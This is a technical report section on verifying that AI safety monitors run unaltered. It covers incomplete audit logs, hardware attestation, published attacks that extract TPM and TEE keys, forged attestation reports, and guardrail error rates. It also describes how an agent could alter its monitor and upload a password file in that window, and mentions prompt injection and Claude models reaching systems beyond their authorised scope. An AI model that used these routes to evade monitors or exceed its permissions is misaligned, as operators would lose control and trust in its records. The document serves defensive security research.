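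What the auditor can notice depends on what happened to the missing records:

| The other three actions | Records the auditor receives | What would reveal the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the monitor | Numbers 1 to 97 | A separate count by the systems that received the actions |
| Had records that someone deleted from the middle | Numbers 1 to 100, with three gaps | The numbering or the hash chain |
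| Had the last three records, which someone deleted | Numbers 1 to 97 | A signed statement of the latest number, kept elsewhere |

Actions that never reach the monitor are the hardest to find, because the monitor's log is accurate for the actions that do reach it. Khare's *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed* gives several ordinary causes of missing actions, drawn from work on a tool that records agents. The recorder may start after the session has begun, a program launched by the agent may run outside the recorder, or a network request may bypass the proxy.

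*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If the audited party supplies the log entries, it can leave out a forbidden action without changing the signatures on the other entries or an outside party's checkpoints of them. The auditor receives the same evidence whether or not the action took place. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. A hash chain kept by the agents' own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

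Proving a violation is therefore much easier than proving that there was none. One authenticated record of an upload, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, can show that the agent broke the rules. To show that it never did, the auditor needs independent records that would have captured any such upload. An individual's draft for agent records, submitted to the IETF, accordingly requires that omissions be detectable and that outsiders be able to verify the evidence without the operator's cooperation.

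*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines the Action Coverage Rate as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Here the rate is 97/100, or 97%, but the three missing actions could be the ones that uploaded the password file. A separate measure, Record Fidelity, covers whether each entry contains enough detail to reconstruct the action. A TRACE record made by cMCP lists the tool, the type of data and the decision for each call, so an auditor might learn that the agent uploaded confidential data but not which file.

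The auditor cannot find the missing actions by examining the 97 records more closely. A list of actions from the systems that received them would help, since the auditor could pick *k* of the 100 at random and ask for the matching records. The chance of picking at least one of the three without a record is

P = 1 − C(97, *k*)/C(100, *k*).

An auditor who picks ten actions has a 27% chance, and needs to pick 54 to exceed 90%. Software can compare the whole list almost as easily, so sampling makes sense only if someone has to examine each action by hand.

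*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiver of each action sign a receipt for it. The code repository, for instance, would sign a receipt for every change the agent submitted, and the auditor could compare these with the monitor's records. Receipts can also go missing, because the operator of the log that stores them might leave some out of its answer or the auditor might search the wrong log. The paper suggests sending every receipt to several independent logs, so that one dishonest operator cannot hide it. But an attacker who receives stolen files will not sign a receipt, so the company also needs a count from its own network equipment.

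### Refusing actions that have no proof

An audit finds a missing record only after the action has taken effect. The code repository can already refuse any change that the monitor has not signed. To stop other unchecked actions too, the company can make every exit demand such a proof, where an exit is any system through which the agent affects the outside world. On the example server, the exits include the code repository and the proxy that connects the server to the internet. An exit that receives a request does the following:

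1. It checks the signature with *pk*_M, the attested public key of the monitor.
2. It hashes the request it has received and compares the result with the hash in the proof.
3. It confirms that the monitor permitted the action under the current version of the rules.
4. It confirms that nobody has used the proof before.

The exit has to hash the exact request, or the agent could get approval for one file and upload another. It also has to reject approvals that have already been used, or the agent could have a small payment approved once and send it fifty times.

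With these checks, the exits would accept the 97 actions with valid proofs and refuse the other three. A missing proof would then mean that the action failed, at least at those exits. This works only if the company has found every exit. Extra network connections could bypass a DPU, and a forgotten password for a cloud service might also provide a way around the checks. The company should test every route it knows of by trying to send a request without a proof, and repeat the test whenever the network changes.

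The Telegram bot provides a proof only when the user asks for one or the agent decides to offer it. A dishonest developer could send only those answers through the guardrail, and every proof that a user checked would be valid. To prevent this, the program that displays answers to the user, which is the last step in a chat service, would have to request a proof for every answer and refuse to display any answer without one.

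## How hardware roots of trust have been defeated

Every proof described so far depends on a private key staying inside its hardware. If an attacker extracts the monitor's key *sk*_M, the code repository will accept changes that the monitor never inspected. With the server's attestation key, the attacker can forge quotes showing the approved rule file while the monitor uses a threshold of 0.99.

Researchers have extracted keys from TPMs, HSMs and TEEs. These attacks differ most in the access they require. A coding agent or a remote intruder can run software on the server but cannot open its case, while an operator can do both.

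### Attacks over a network or through software

The ROCA flaw required the least access, because an attacker needed the public key but no contact with the chip that generated it. The flaw was in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon, whose TPMs, smartcards and other security chips used it to create RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, N = *p* × *q*, and the key is safe only while nobody can work out *p* and *q* from N. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found in *ROCA* that the library chose primes with a particular structure, which made N much easier to factor.

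A server gives the public half of its attestation key to every verifier, so anyone who obtained a weak public key could calculate the private half and forge quotes. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take one processor core 140.8 years, or cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. The work is easy to split, so 1,000 cores would need about 51 days. Breaking a 1,024-bit key cost $40 to $80. Three weeks after its first warning, CERT-EU, the EU's computer emergency team, reported more efficient attacks in an update to its *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017).

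Certification did not catch the flaw, which dated back to at least 2012. Affected devices had certificates under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

Infineon's firmware update corrected the way the chips create keys, but it didn't fix existing weak keys, so their owners also have to create new keys and have them certified. Elliptic-curve keys from the same chips were unaffected. The structure that weakens the RSA keys is quick to detect in the public key, so a verifier can test each key and reject the weak ones.

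The TPM-Fail attack, disclosed in 2019, relied on timing a TPM as it produced signatures. In some TPMs, the time taken to compute certain elliptic-curve signatures varied slightly with secret numbers in the calculation. *TPM-FAIL* describes how an attacker can recover the private key from enough of these timings. The researchers needed about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes against Intel's firmware TPM, and fewer than 40,000 signatures against a discrete STMicroelectronics TPM that had a Common Criteria certificate.

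According to The Register, an attacker on the same machine as the Intel TPM can recover a key in 4 to 20 minutes, depending on the attacker's privileges. Over a network, the researchers recovered a VPN server's key in about five hours. If the example server had an affected TPM, an agent that could request quotes on it could probably time them in the same way. The attack defeats the guarantee that administrators can use a TPM's key but cannot copy it. Intel released new firmware and STMicroelectronics issued a new chip, according to Nexus Decode's *TPM–Fail* (2019), which reprints the researchers' FAQ.

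A single flaw can also affect TPMs from many manufacturers, because many of them use reference code published by the Trusted Computing Group. In 2023, the security firm Quarkslab reported that a malformed command could make this code read or write two bytes beyond the memory reserved for the command. Software with access to the TPM could use these flaws to crash it, and possibly to read secrets or run code inside it. The Trusted Computing Group published a correction, but each manufacturer had to update its own products. A virtual TPM is easier to update because it is an ordinary program, but a customer who rents the server depends on the cloud provider to update it.

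HSMs have had software flaws too. In *Everybody be Cool, This Is a Robbery!*, Bédrune and Campana (2019) described an attack on one vendor's HSM. Errors in its command interface let them take control of it without logging in and retrieve all its keys. A flaw in how it checked firmware signatures also let them install altered firmware that survived later updates. The vendor issued corrected firmware.

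If the example company kept its rule-signing key in such an HSM, an intruder who could reach the device could copy the key and sign any rule file. A quorum would still protect the company, but only if the host enforced it and the approvers kept their keys in different makes of HSM.

A TEE also depends on the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that its manufacturer can update. Unmitigated Risk, a practitioner's blog, lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against changes to memory. It also records that Google found in February 2025 that AMD used a weak hash to check microcode signatures, which made it possible to load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could then change how the processor runs the monitor's confidential VM. AMD's fix included new microcode, and a verifier can reject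 machines without it by checking the version numbers in SEV-SNP reports.

### Attacks on a TPM by someone who can open the case

A discrete TPM exchanges data with the processor over wires on the circuit board, and a sealed disk key may cross them unencrypted when the TPM releases it. In 2024, a security researcher known as stacksmashing showed that a device costing less than $10 could read the key from an older laptop in 43 seconds. The PCR policy does not prevent this, because the laptop has started its approved software and the TPM releases the key as designed.

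An attacker who reads the wires can learn the secrets that cross them, but not the attestation key, which stays in the chip. An attacker who wants to deceive a verifier gains more by altering the traffic. Boone (2018), of the security firm NCC Group, built a device called TPM Genie that sits between the TPM and the rest of the machine and replaces the measurements sent to the chip. The TPM then signs values that match approved software, even though the machine loaded different software.

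TPM 2.0 can encrypt and authenticate its exchanges with software, which protects a disk key in transit if the software uses the feature. The first boot measurements are harder to protect because the code that sends them usually shares no secret with the TPM.

A firmware TPM has no such wires, but Jacob, Werling and colleagues (*faulTPM*, 2023) broke AMD's version by attacking the security processor that runs it. They briefly disturbed the chip's power supply to cause an error, a technique called voltage fault injection, and extracted a secret unique to that chip. They then used this secret to derive the keys that protect the TPM's stored data. The attack requires two to three hours of physical access and exposes everything the TPM stores or seals, regardless of the PCR values or passphrases its policies require.

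Creating a new attestation key afterwards doesn't restore trust. According to Jacob and colleagues, an attacker who has the chip's secret only needs to read the firmware storage again to defeat any protection based on the TPM. In practice the company would have to replace the processor. The researchers also tested disk encryption and found that Microsoft's BitLocker keeps some protection if the user also sets a strong PIN, while a simpler design with a PIN left the disk completely exposed. A passphrase without a TPM can therefore be safer than a short PIN with a broken TPM.

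GPUs are open to similar attacks. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher called Kate used voltage fault injection to rewrite locked settings on an NVIDIA data centre chip and switch on memory the company had disabled. She says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for the attack. TechRadar does not report that she extracted attestation keys, and the chip predates NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. But the case suggests AI systems are reducing the expertise an owner needs to attack hardware.

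### Attacks on the memory of a TEE

Processors encrypt a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory chips. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection with an interposer, a small board placed between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to data protected by Intel's SGX, and a way past SEV-SNP's attestation |
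| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key for SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | A key for forging SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues built Battering RAM, whose interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and later redirects encrypted data. Seto and colleagues built WireTap, which only records the traffic. Largely the same team then attacked the newer DDR5 memory with TEE.fail.

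The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. In simplified form, the processor computes

*c* = Enc(*K*, *address*, *data*),

so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer without *K* can notice when a value recurs, and can use the pattern to work out what a program is doing. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that SGX on personal computers did not have this weakness, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up the stronger method to support up to 1 TB on servers.

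Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. They extracted an Intel key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date.

Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran in a confidential VM on AMD's newest server processors. The monitor's key *sk*_M would be exposed to the same attack. The operator could let the approved monitor start and pass its checks, then copy *sk*_M and sign any upload without sending it to the monitor.

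### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attacker who breaks into one confidential VM can interfere with the monitor only on that VM, and may lose access at the next update or restart. Stealing an attestation key avoids both limits, because the attacker can then sign reports on any computer, including one without a TEE.

Suppose the operator has extracted such a key, *sk*_A, and wants to run a monitor with a threshold of 0.99. The verifier sends a nonce *n* and expects a report with the approved launch measurement L, debugging switched off, and the value *d* = H(*pk*_M || *n* || *r*), where *r* is the hash of version 42. The operator generates a new key pair, puts its public half in place of *pk*_M, and computes

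σ = Sign(*sk*_A, L || *debug off* || *d*).

The verifier's checks all succeed because the nonce is new, L is correct and the operator holds the private key for the encrypted connection. Binding the report to the connection stops an operator from forwarding a genuine report from elsewhere, but not from forging a whole one. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this by running AI services without any TEE while passing both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation.

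The damage also extends beyond the owner of the broken machine. Many verifiers accept a report from any genuine processor of an approved type, so one extracted key can impersonate all of them. If attackers have independently extracted the key of each accepted processor with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* keys is in the wrong hands is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.1%, this probability is about 1% for ten processors but more than 99.99% for 10,000. The example company can reduce *N* by accepting reports only from the processors it owns.

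### Relay attacks

An attacker can fool a verifier without stealing a key by forwarding its request to an approved machine nearby. Parno described this in 2008 as the cuckoo attack, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*. In his version, malware on a user's computer passes the user's request to a TPM that the attacker controls elsewhere. That TPM is genuine and accurately reports the approved software, but the software is running on the attacker's machine instead of the user's.

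As a defence, Parno proposed that the manufacturer print a code containing the hash of the TPM's key on the computer's case, so that the user could scan and compare it. A dedicated physical connection to the TPM would also work, since malware could not redirect it. Both methods require physical access to the computer, so they don't suit a customer who never visits the data centre.

For remote machines, the company can record each TPM's key when the server is delivered and accept only that key from the server afterwards. This works if the server was genuine on arrival and someone trustworthy made the record. Platform certificates from the manufacturer give similar assurance. Measuring response time is less useful. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the round trip to a machine 100 kilometres away adds only about one millisecond to a quote that may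 take several hundred milliseconds.

Chuang and colleagues also used their forged Intel reports to pass off an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as coming from their own machine. The defense described earlier, in which the confidential VM checks the GPU and includes its report in the processor's evidence, does not prevent this if the attacker can forge that evidence.

### Leaked platform keys and compromised management controllers

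Attackers can also target the firmware that starts before the operating system. Secure boot relies on a platform key, whose holder can change the list of signers that the firmware accepts. In 2024, the security firm Binarly reported in its PKfail research that hundreds of device models had shipped with a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and that the key's private half had leaked. An attacker with administrator rights on such a machine could approve a malicious bootloader. Secure boot would then accept it, but measured boot would still record the new bootloader and the changed list. A firmware update that replaces the test key fixes this.

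A 2023 leak from the computer maker MSI was potentially more serious. Binarly found that it included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware code that the processor runs. An attacker with such a key and write access to the firmware chip could install altered code at the start of the measurement chain and falsify later measurements. The leak is also harder to fix, because manufacturers permanently write a hash of the matching public key into the hardware.

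Server management controllers are another weak point, since they can install firmware even when the server is off. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in one set of controller firmware and built nine working exploits, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. In January 2026, Binarly announced two flaws in Supermicro's controllers that let attackers install malicious firmware. Binarly, which sells protection against such attacks, says this kind of malware can survive the standard procedure for preparing a server for a new user. A clean replacement for a failed server therefore requires different hardware, or at least verified firmware.

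### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack of this kind on AI infrastructure, using an NVIDIA computing platform to change a model's weights in memory while the model was running. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which carries a CNN report, describes one altered model that gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and another that told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

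The attacker generally needs network access to the server's data processing unit or management controller, and certain security settings must be off. The attack then takes less than a minute. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change "could bias the model toward weakening certificate validation" in the code it writes.

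Eclypsium tampered with the models that answer users, but a classifier's weights would be vulnerable to the same attack. An attacker could make the example server's classifier give low scores to password uploads, and the load-time checks would still pass. NVIDIA's Sentry monitor relies on a DPU's ability to read the host's memory, and Eclypsium used a DPU's access to change that memory. A company that moves its monitor to a DPU therefore has to protect the DPU at least as well as the host.

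NVIDIA told CNN that it found nothing in the scenarios "the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how companies configure them. A verifier should therefore require evidence of those settings as well as the firmware version.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Eclypsium sells security products for AI infrastructure and belongs to NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's website, describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA, which had announced its own agent security platform a month earlier. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor, called the attacks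 "fundamentally the same" as other attacks that use a device's direct access to memory. Neither expert is reported to have repeated the experiment.

### The vendors' replies and the dishonest operator

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. AMD writes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope and has indicated that a microcode update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory.

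This position is reasonable for many customers. General-purpose servers lack the tamper-detecting enclosure of a high-level HSM, and adding one would make them more expensive and harder to repair. Data centres already have guards, locks and cameras. If the example company worries about its coding agent, TEE.fail matters little, since the agent cannot attach a board to the memory. The position is also reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud provider to keep others away from the servers it rents.

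The case for excluding physical attacks fails when the operator being checked owns the machines. The operator controls the guards, locks and cameras, and can open a server without anyone objecting. The vendors' exclusion then covers the attacker that the customer wants the hardware to stop. A valid report still shows that the operator either ran the approved monitor or carried out a physical attack, but the customer cannot tell which.

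The cost of the attack is unlikely to deter an operator. Let *S* be what the operator saves by skipping the monitor, *A* the cost of the attack, *p* the probability of discovery and *F* the resulting loss. Cheating pays if

*S* > *A* + *pF*.

For an operator that spends $2 million a year on running monitors, a $1,000 interposer would pay for itself in less than five hours, so any deterrence has to come from *pF*. Forged reports look the same as genuine ones and so do not raise *p*. Discovery therefore depends on inspections, staff who speak up, or records kept by other organisations.

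NVIDIA promotes TEEs as a way for companies to run other firms' models on their own premises without exposing the weights to administrators. TEEs can protect the weights from an administrator's software privileges, but such marketing can obscure how much weaker the protection is against an administrator with unsupervised physical access to the machine.

After the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, some blockchain services that rely on TEEs began to verify where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe two methods: checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. Both transfer trust from the processor to whoever guards the building. A customer who distrusts an AI company could accept this if an independent cloud provider housed the servers. If the AI company owned the data centre, the customer would need an outside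 party to control access to the machines, or at least to seal and inspect them.

### Revocation, firmware updates and minimum versions

When someone discovers that a key has leaked, the manufacturer or the company's own certificate authority can revoke the key's certificate. Verifiers then reject every report signed with that key, if they check for revocations. This helps after a published attack, but an operator who secretly extracts a key from its own server has no reason to disclose the theft, and the forged reports contain nothing that would prompt a revocation.

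Firmware flaws are easier to recover from, because a manufacturer can tie attestation keys to the firmware version. Let *s* be a secret in the chip, *N* the highest possible version number and H^*j* the result of applying a hash function *j* times. The chip can derive the key for version *v* from

*k*_v = H^(*N* − *v*)(*s*).

Firmware at version 7 receives *k*₇. It can hash this key once to get *k*₆, but cannot reverse the hash to get *k*₈. If an attacker exploits a flaw in version 7 and steals its key, the manufacturer can release version 8, which signs with a key the attacker does not have. The verifier then sets 8 as its minimum version. Otherwise, the attacker could keep presenting version 7 reports, much as an attacker can reinstall old detection rules that still have a valid signature.

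The method does not help if the attacker has extracted *s*, for example with a fault injection attack like faulTPM, because anyone with *s* can derive the keys for every version. It also does little against memory-bus attacks, because an operator who used an interposer to read the key for version 7 can read the new key the same way after the update. A verifier cannot solve this by raising the minimum version, because no corrected version exists for current processors.

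The company must also choose when to raise the minimum. If it does so on the day a fix appears, every server that has not yet installed the fix fails its check. If it waits 30 days, an attacker can use the flaw for 30 more days. During that period, the company could keep an unpatched server running but withdraw its most valuable credentials, such as write access to the code repository. If the fix requires a new chip, the delay lasts as long as it takes to buy and install one.

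The company also has to decide what to do with old evidence. The ROCA flaw existed for at least five years before its disclosure. Anyone who has factored a weak key can backdate a quote, so an auditor needs independent proof that an old quote dates from before the attack became practical. Without that proof, the auditor should treat the period the quote covers as unverified. The same applies to quotes that a quantum computer might one day forge.

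Replacing a root key takes longer than replacing a server's key, because every machine that trusts the old one needs an update. NVIDIA (2026) gives an example in its release notes for BlueField-2 firmware. Microsoft was retiring a 2011 certificate authority that secure boot uses to check such firmware, so NVIDIA planned to sign all releases from February 2026 under the authority's 2023 successor. It told customers to add the new authority to their servers by 27 June 2026, or some of the device's firmware might fail to load at start-up. After a key theft, a company would have to make the same change without years of notice, while an attacker could already sign firmware that its servers accept.

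## What an unaltered monitor shows about an AI system's behaviour

Suppose none of these attacks has happened, the example server passes every check, and the approved monitor is running with version 42 of its rules. The coding agent then tries to upload a password file. The attestation report gives a customer good reason to believe that the monitor is the approved one, but not that it will stop the upload.

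### From a valid report to a blocked upload

To get from the report to a blocked upload, the customer has to accept six claims, each of which depends on those above it:

| Claim | On the example server | Does the hardware support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine hardware | A real TPM or TEE signed the report, and nobody else has its key | Yes, apart from physical attacks |
| Expected measurement | The monitor, rules and weights match the approved hashes | Yes |
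| Correct program | The approved monitor applies its rules as its developers intended | No |
| All relevant activity seen | The upload passes through the monitor | Partly, if every exit refuses unsigned actions |
| Harm recognised | The rules or the classifier identify the upload as dangerous | No |
| Response in time | The monitor blocks the upload before the file leaves | Partly, if every exit waits for the monitor's signature |

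SolarWinds' backdoored update and CrowdStrike's faulty one each came from the genuine vendor, so a matching measurement is no evidence that the approved program works. A monitor can also receive every action and still lack information. For example, a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning would detect less if a new version of the AI model wrote down less of its planning, even though the monitor's own program, rules and weights still matched. A monitor that only alerts a person may detect the six-second upload but not stop it, because the upload ends before anyone reads the alert.

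In MITRE's draft framework, Spina and colleagues set a question for each layer of evidence. For the runtime layer, they ask whether the workload "is behaving as expected". The evidence for this layer consists of processes, network connections and system calls, which reveal little about the AI system's conduct. For example, a chatbot uses much the same system calls whether it explains how to make a poison or how to make soup.

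### How often an intact guardrail is wrong

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* reports the accuracy of the two guardrails in its tests. Llama Guard 3 judged messages from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and Loki checked factual claims. Precision is the share of a guardrail's assignments to a category that were correct. Recall is the share of a category's items that the guardrail found.

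| Guardrail | Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki | Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54, so an intact and fully attested copy would pass about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe items like those in the test. Each could carry a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. Llama Guard 3 is an older classifier, and the purpose of the research was to test the proofs, not to improve the classifier's accuracy. A newer classifier may miss far fewer items, but a customer could not learn this from the attestation report, which would contain a different hash and no accuracy figure.

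False alarms are also a problem. The figures imply that about 23% of the test items were unsafe, whereas dangerous actions are probably much rarer in a coding agent's ordinary work. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would flag 54 of the dangerous actions and about 11,000 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. A security team with that many alarms would probably raise the threshold, and the classifier would then miss more dangerous actions.

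The proof can even help a dishonest developer. Users can check the guardrail's measurement only if the guardrail's code is public, so the developer can run a private copy and reword harmful answers until one passes. In the researchers' example, a financial news agent does this to mislead its users while presenting valid proofs. The researchers warn against advertising the system as "proof-of-safety" and recommend that users insist on guardrails the research community considers best practice. They expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement, because few will evaluate a guardrail themselves.

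### Multiplying the probabilities

The chain of claims can be written as a product of probabilities. Let *r* be the probability that the approved monitor is running unaltered, which covers both the genuine hardware and the expected measurement. Let the other factors be the probabilities of the remaining claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability that the monitor stops a dangerous action is

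P = *r* × *p*_program × *p*_seen × *p*_recognised × *p*_time.

Take 0.98 for a correct program, 0.95 for seeing the action, 0.54 for recognising it and 0.95 for responding in time. Only the 0.54 comes from a measurement, and the other values are illustrative. Together they give P = 0.478 × *r*. The value of *r* depends on whether the company checks the monitor and whether anyone tampers with it:

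| | *r* without attestation | P | *r* with attestation | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tampers | 0.99 | 47.3% | 0.999 | 47.7% |
| Someone tampers | 0.10 | 4.8% | 0.95 | 45.4% |

When nobody tampers, attestation adds less than half a percentage point to P, because it only catches the occasional accident. Raising recognition from 0.54 to 0.90 would help far more, bringing P to about 79% even without attestation. When someone does tamper, attestation adds about 40 points, and a better classifier helps little without it because the attacker can replace the classifier.

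These figures treat each factor as a fixed average, which is misleading when the monitor is under attack. A monitor that is altered for one minute a day is intact more than 99.9% of the time, so *r* is above 0.999 if the timing of the agent's dangerous actions is unrelated to the alteration. But if the agent is the one altering the monitor, it can upload the file during that minute, and *r* for that upload is zero.

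An attacker who can no longer alter the monitor may also look for ways of phrasing commands that it fails to recognise. If the new phrasing lowers recognition from 0.54 to 0.10, P falls to about 9% although the monitor is intact. Llama Guard's score of 0.54 gives little idea of how it would do against such an attacker, because jailbreak attempts, meaning messages designed to get past a model's safeguards, make up only 1.78% of ToxicChat (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Attestable Audits*).

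Attestation is still useful against this attacker because one successful edit to the threshold lets every later action through. A reworded command has to get past the monitor each time, and the security team can add a rule against it in version 43.

### The identity of a model and its dispositions

The company could extend its checks to the agent by including a hash of the AI model's weights in the report. In simplified form, the model's output is

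*y* = *f*(*W*, *s*, *c*),

where *W* is the weights, *s* the system prompt and *c* everything else the model reads during the task, such as the user's request, tool results and retrieved documents. The hash H(*W*) lets a verifier confirm that this is the same model the company tested. It does not describe the model's dispositions, meaning how the model tends to act in different circumstances.

A verifier can tell by comparing hashes that a model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The hash changes whether someone makes a harmless edit to one weight or retrains the model to copy passwords.

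The same weights can also produce very different behaviour. The agent might read the company's documentation and fix a bug on Monday, then on Tuesday follow a hidden instruction in a web page to send the server's configuration files to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. The weights, the system prompt and the monitor's files have the same hashes on both days. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a model's outputs can shift without any change to its code, and they place prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation.

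*Who Governs the Machine?* adds that agents take in documents, emails and databases, and that some keep a memory between sessions, so an instruction planted in March could affect an action in June. It also notes that an agent can produce an outcome nobody approved through a series of steps it had permission to take. The example agent might have permission to read the password file for a backup, compress files and upload archives to a permitted host.

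Measuring more of the inputs narrows the gap. If the system prompt is in a file that IMA hashes, a verifier can check *s* as well as *W*. For retrieved data, MITRE's framework calls for a signed list of approved sources, with hashes of document collections, and a runtime check that the AI system connects only to those sources. But nobody can publish a reference value for a web page that does not exist yet, and an approved database can contain a planted instruction. The framework leaves outside tools to detect changes in a model's behaviour and defers the format for reporting those changes to a later version.

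### Approved settings that are wrong

A verifier compares the running settings with the approved ones, so it can detect an accidental change but not an error in the approved settings.

An internal flag kept Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons off its human feedback platforms for 11 months. A verifier's check of the flag would have failed on the first day if the approved settings for those platforms had required the classifiers to be on. But every check would have passed if engineers had copied the reference values from the running system, or had approved the flag without realising which platforms used it.

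Test environments can also be approved with the wrong settings. When Anthropic's Claude models reached systems outside their authorised scope in 2026, attestation would have flagged a wrong setting only if it differed from the approved one. If an evaluation team approves a sandbox with an open route to the internet, the sandbox passes its check. Investigators could later use a signed record of the settings to identify every test run that used them.

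Checking what the settings do would be more useful. Before each evaluation, a measured program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address, and a TEE could sign the result. The evaluation would start only if the attempt failed. For the classifiers, a similar program could send a harmless test message through each platform and confirm that the classifier blocked it. These checks would cover only the addresses and platforms tried, but they wouldn't depend on anyone having approved the right settings.

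### From hashes to properties

The signed result of such a test is a simple example of property attestation, in which a machine gives evidence that its software has some property, rather than that it matches a particular hash. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed the idea in 2004. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a trusted authority publishes a set R_Q of measurements for systems that have property Q. A machine sends its signed measurement *h*, and the verifier accepts that the machine has the property if *h* is in R_Q.

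For example, an auditor might test versions 42, 43 and 44 of the rule file, find that all of them block uploads to file-sharing sites, and publish their hashes. A customer could then accept a server using any of these versions without reading the rules, and the company could switch between them without consulting the customer. The customer would still rely on the auditor to have tested the versions properly.

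*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses hardware to certify the test itself. The paper starts from model cards, the short documents in which developers describe how they trained a model and how well it performs. A dishonest developer can put any figure in one. The hosting company Hugging Face offers to calculate and sign figures itself, but only those it can compute, and the developer has to hand over the model.

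Their system runs the calculation in a TEE on the developer's own machine. To attest a model's accuracy, it works as follows:

1. The TEE measures the evaluation program.
2. The program loads the model and a test dataset and hashes both.
3. It runs the model on the dataset and calculates the accuracy *a*.
4. The TEE signs a statement that contains H(*model*), H(*dataset*) and *a*, together with the program's measurement.

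The verifier never receives the weights. The same method can show that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset, that the model resists a set of deliberately misleading inputs, or that a particular output came from a particular model and input. Some claims, such as where the training data came from, cannot be proved by calculation, so the verifier needs a certificate from someone it trusts.

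The main alternative to a trusted execution environment (TEE) is a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs or relying on a chip. Duddu and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge scheme that needed 72 seconds for a single training pass of a simple statistical model over about 262,000 records. They consider TEEs more practical because neural networks are much larger than that model.

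### An audit in which both sides keep their secrets

An auditor who tests a company's classifier usually wants to keep the test questions secret, because the company could otherwise train the classifier on them. The company wants to keep the weights secret. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol for this situation:

1. A TEE starts from a public image, creates a key pair and attests the public key.
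2. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then encrypts its model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test program and data.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and outputs a single overall score *R*.
4. The TEE signs the hashes of the model, the test program and the data together with *R*, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
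5. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the audited one and refuses to run a different model. It signs each answer together with the prompt and *R*.

The last step prevents a company from having one model audited and then serving another. Schnabl and colleagues add that it prevents honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

A prototype built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave could not use a GPU, so the model was compressed by storing each weight in 4 bits.

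| | Compressed model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU, without a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

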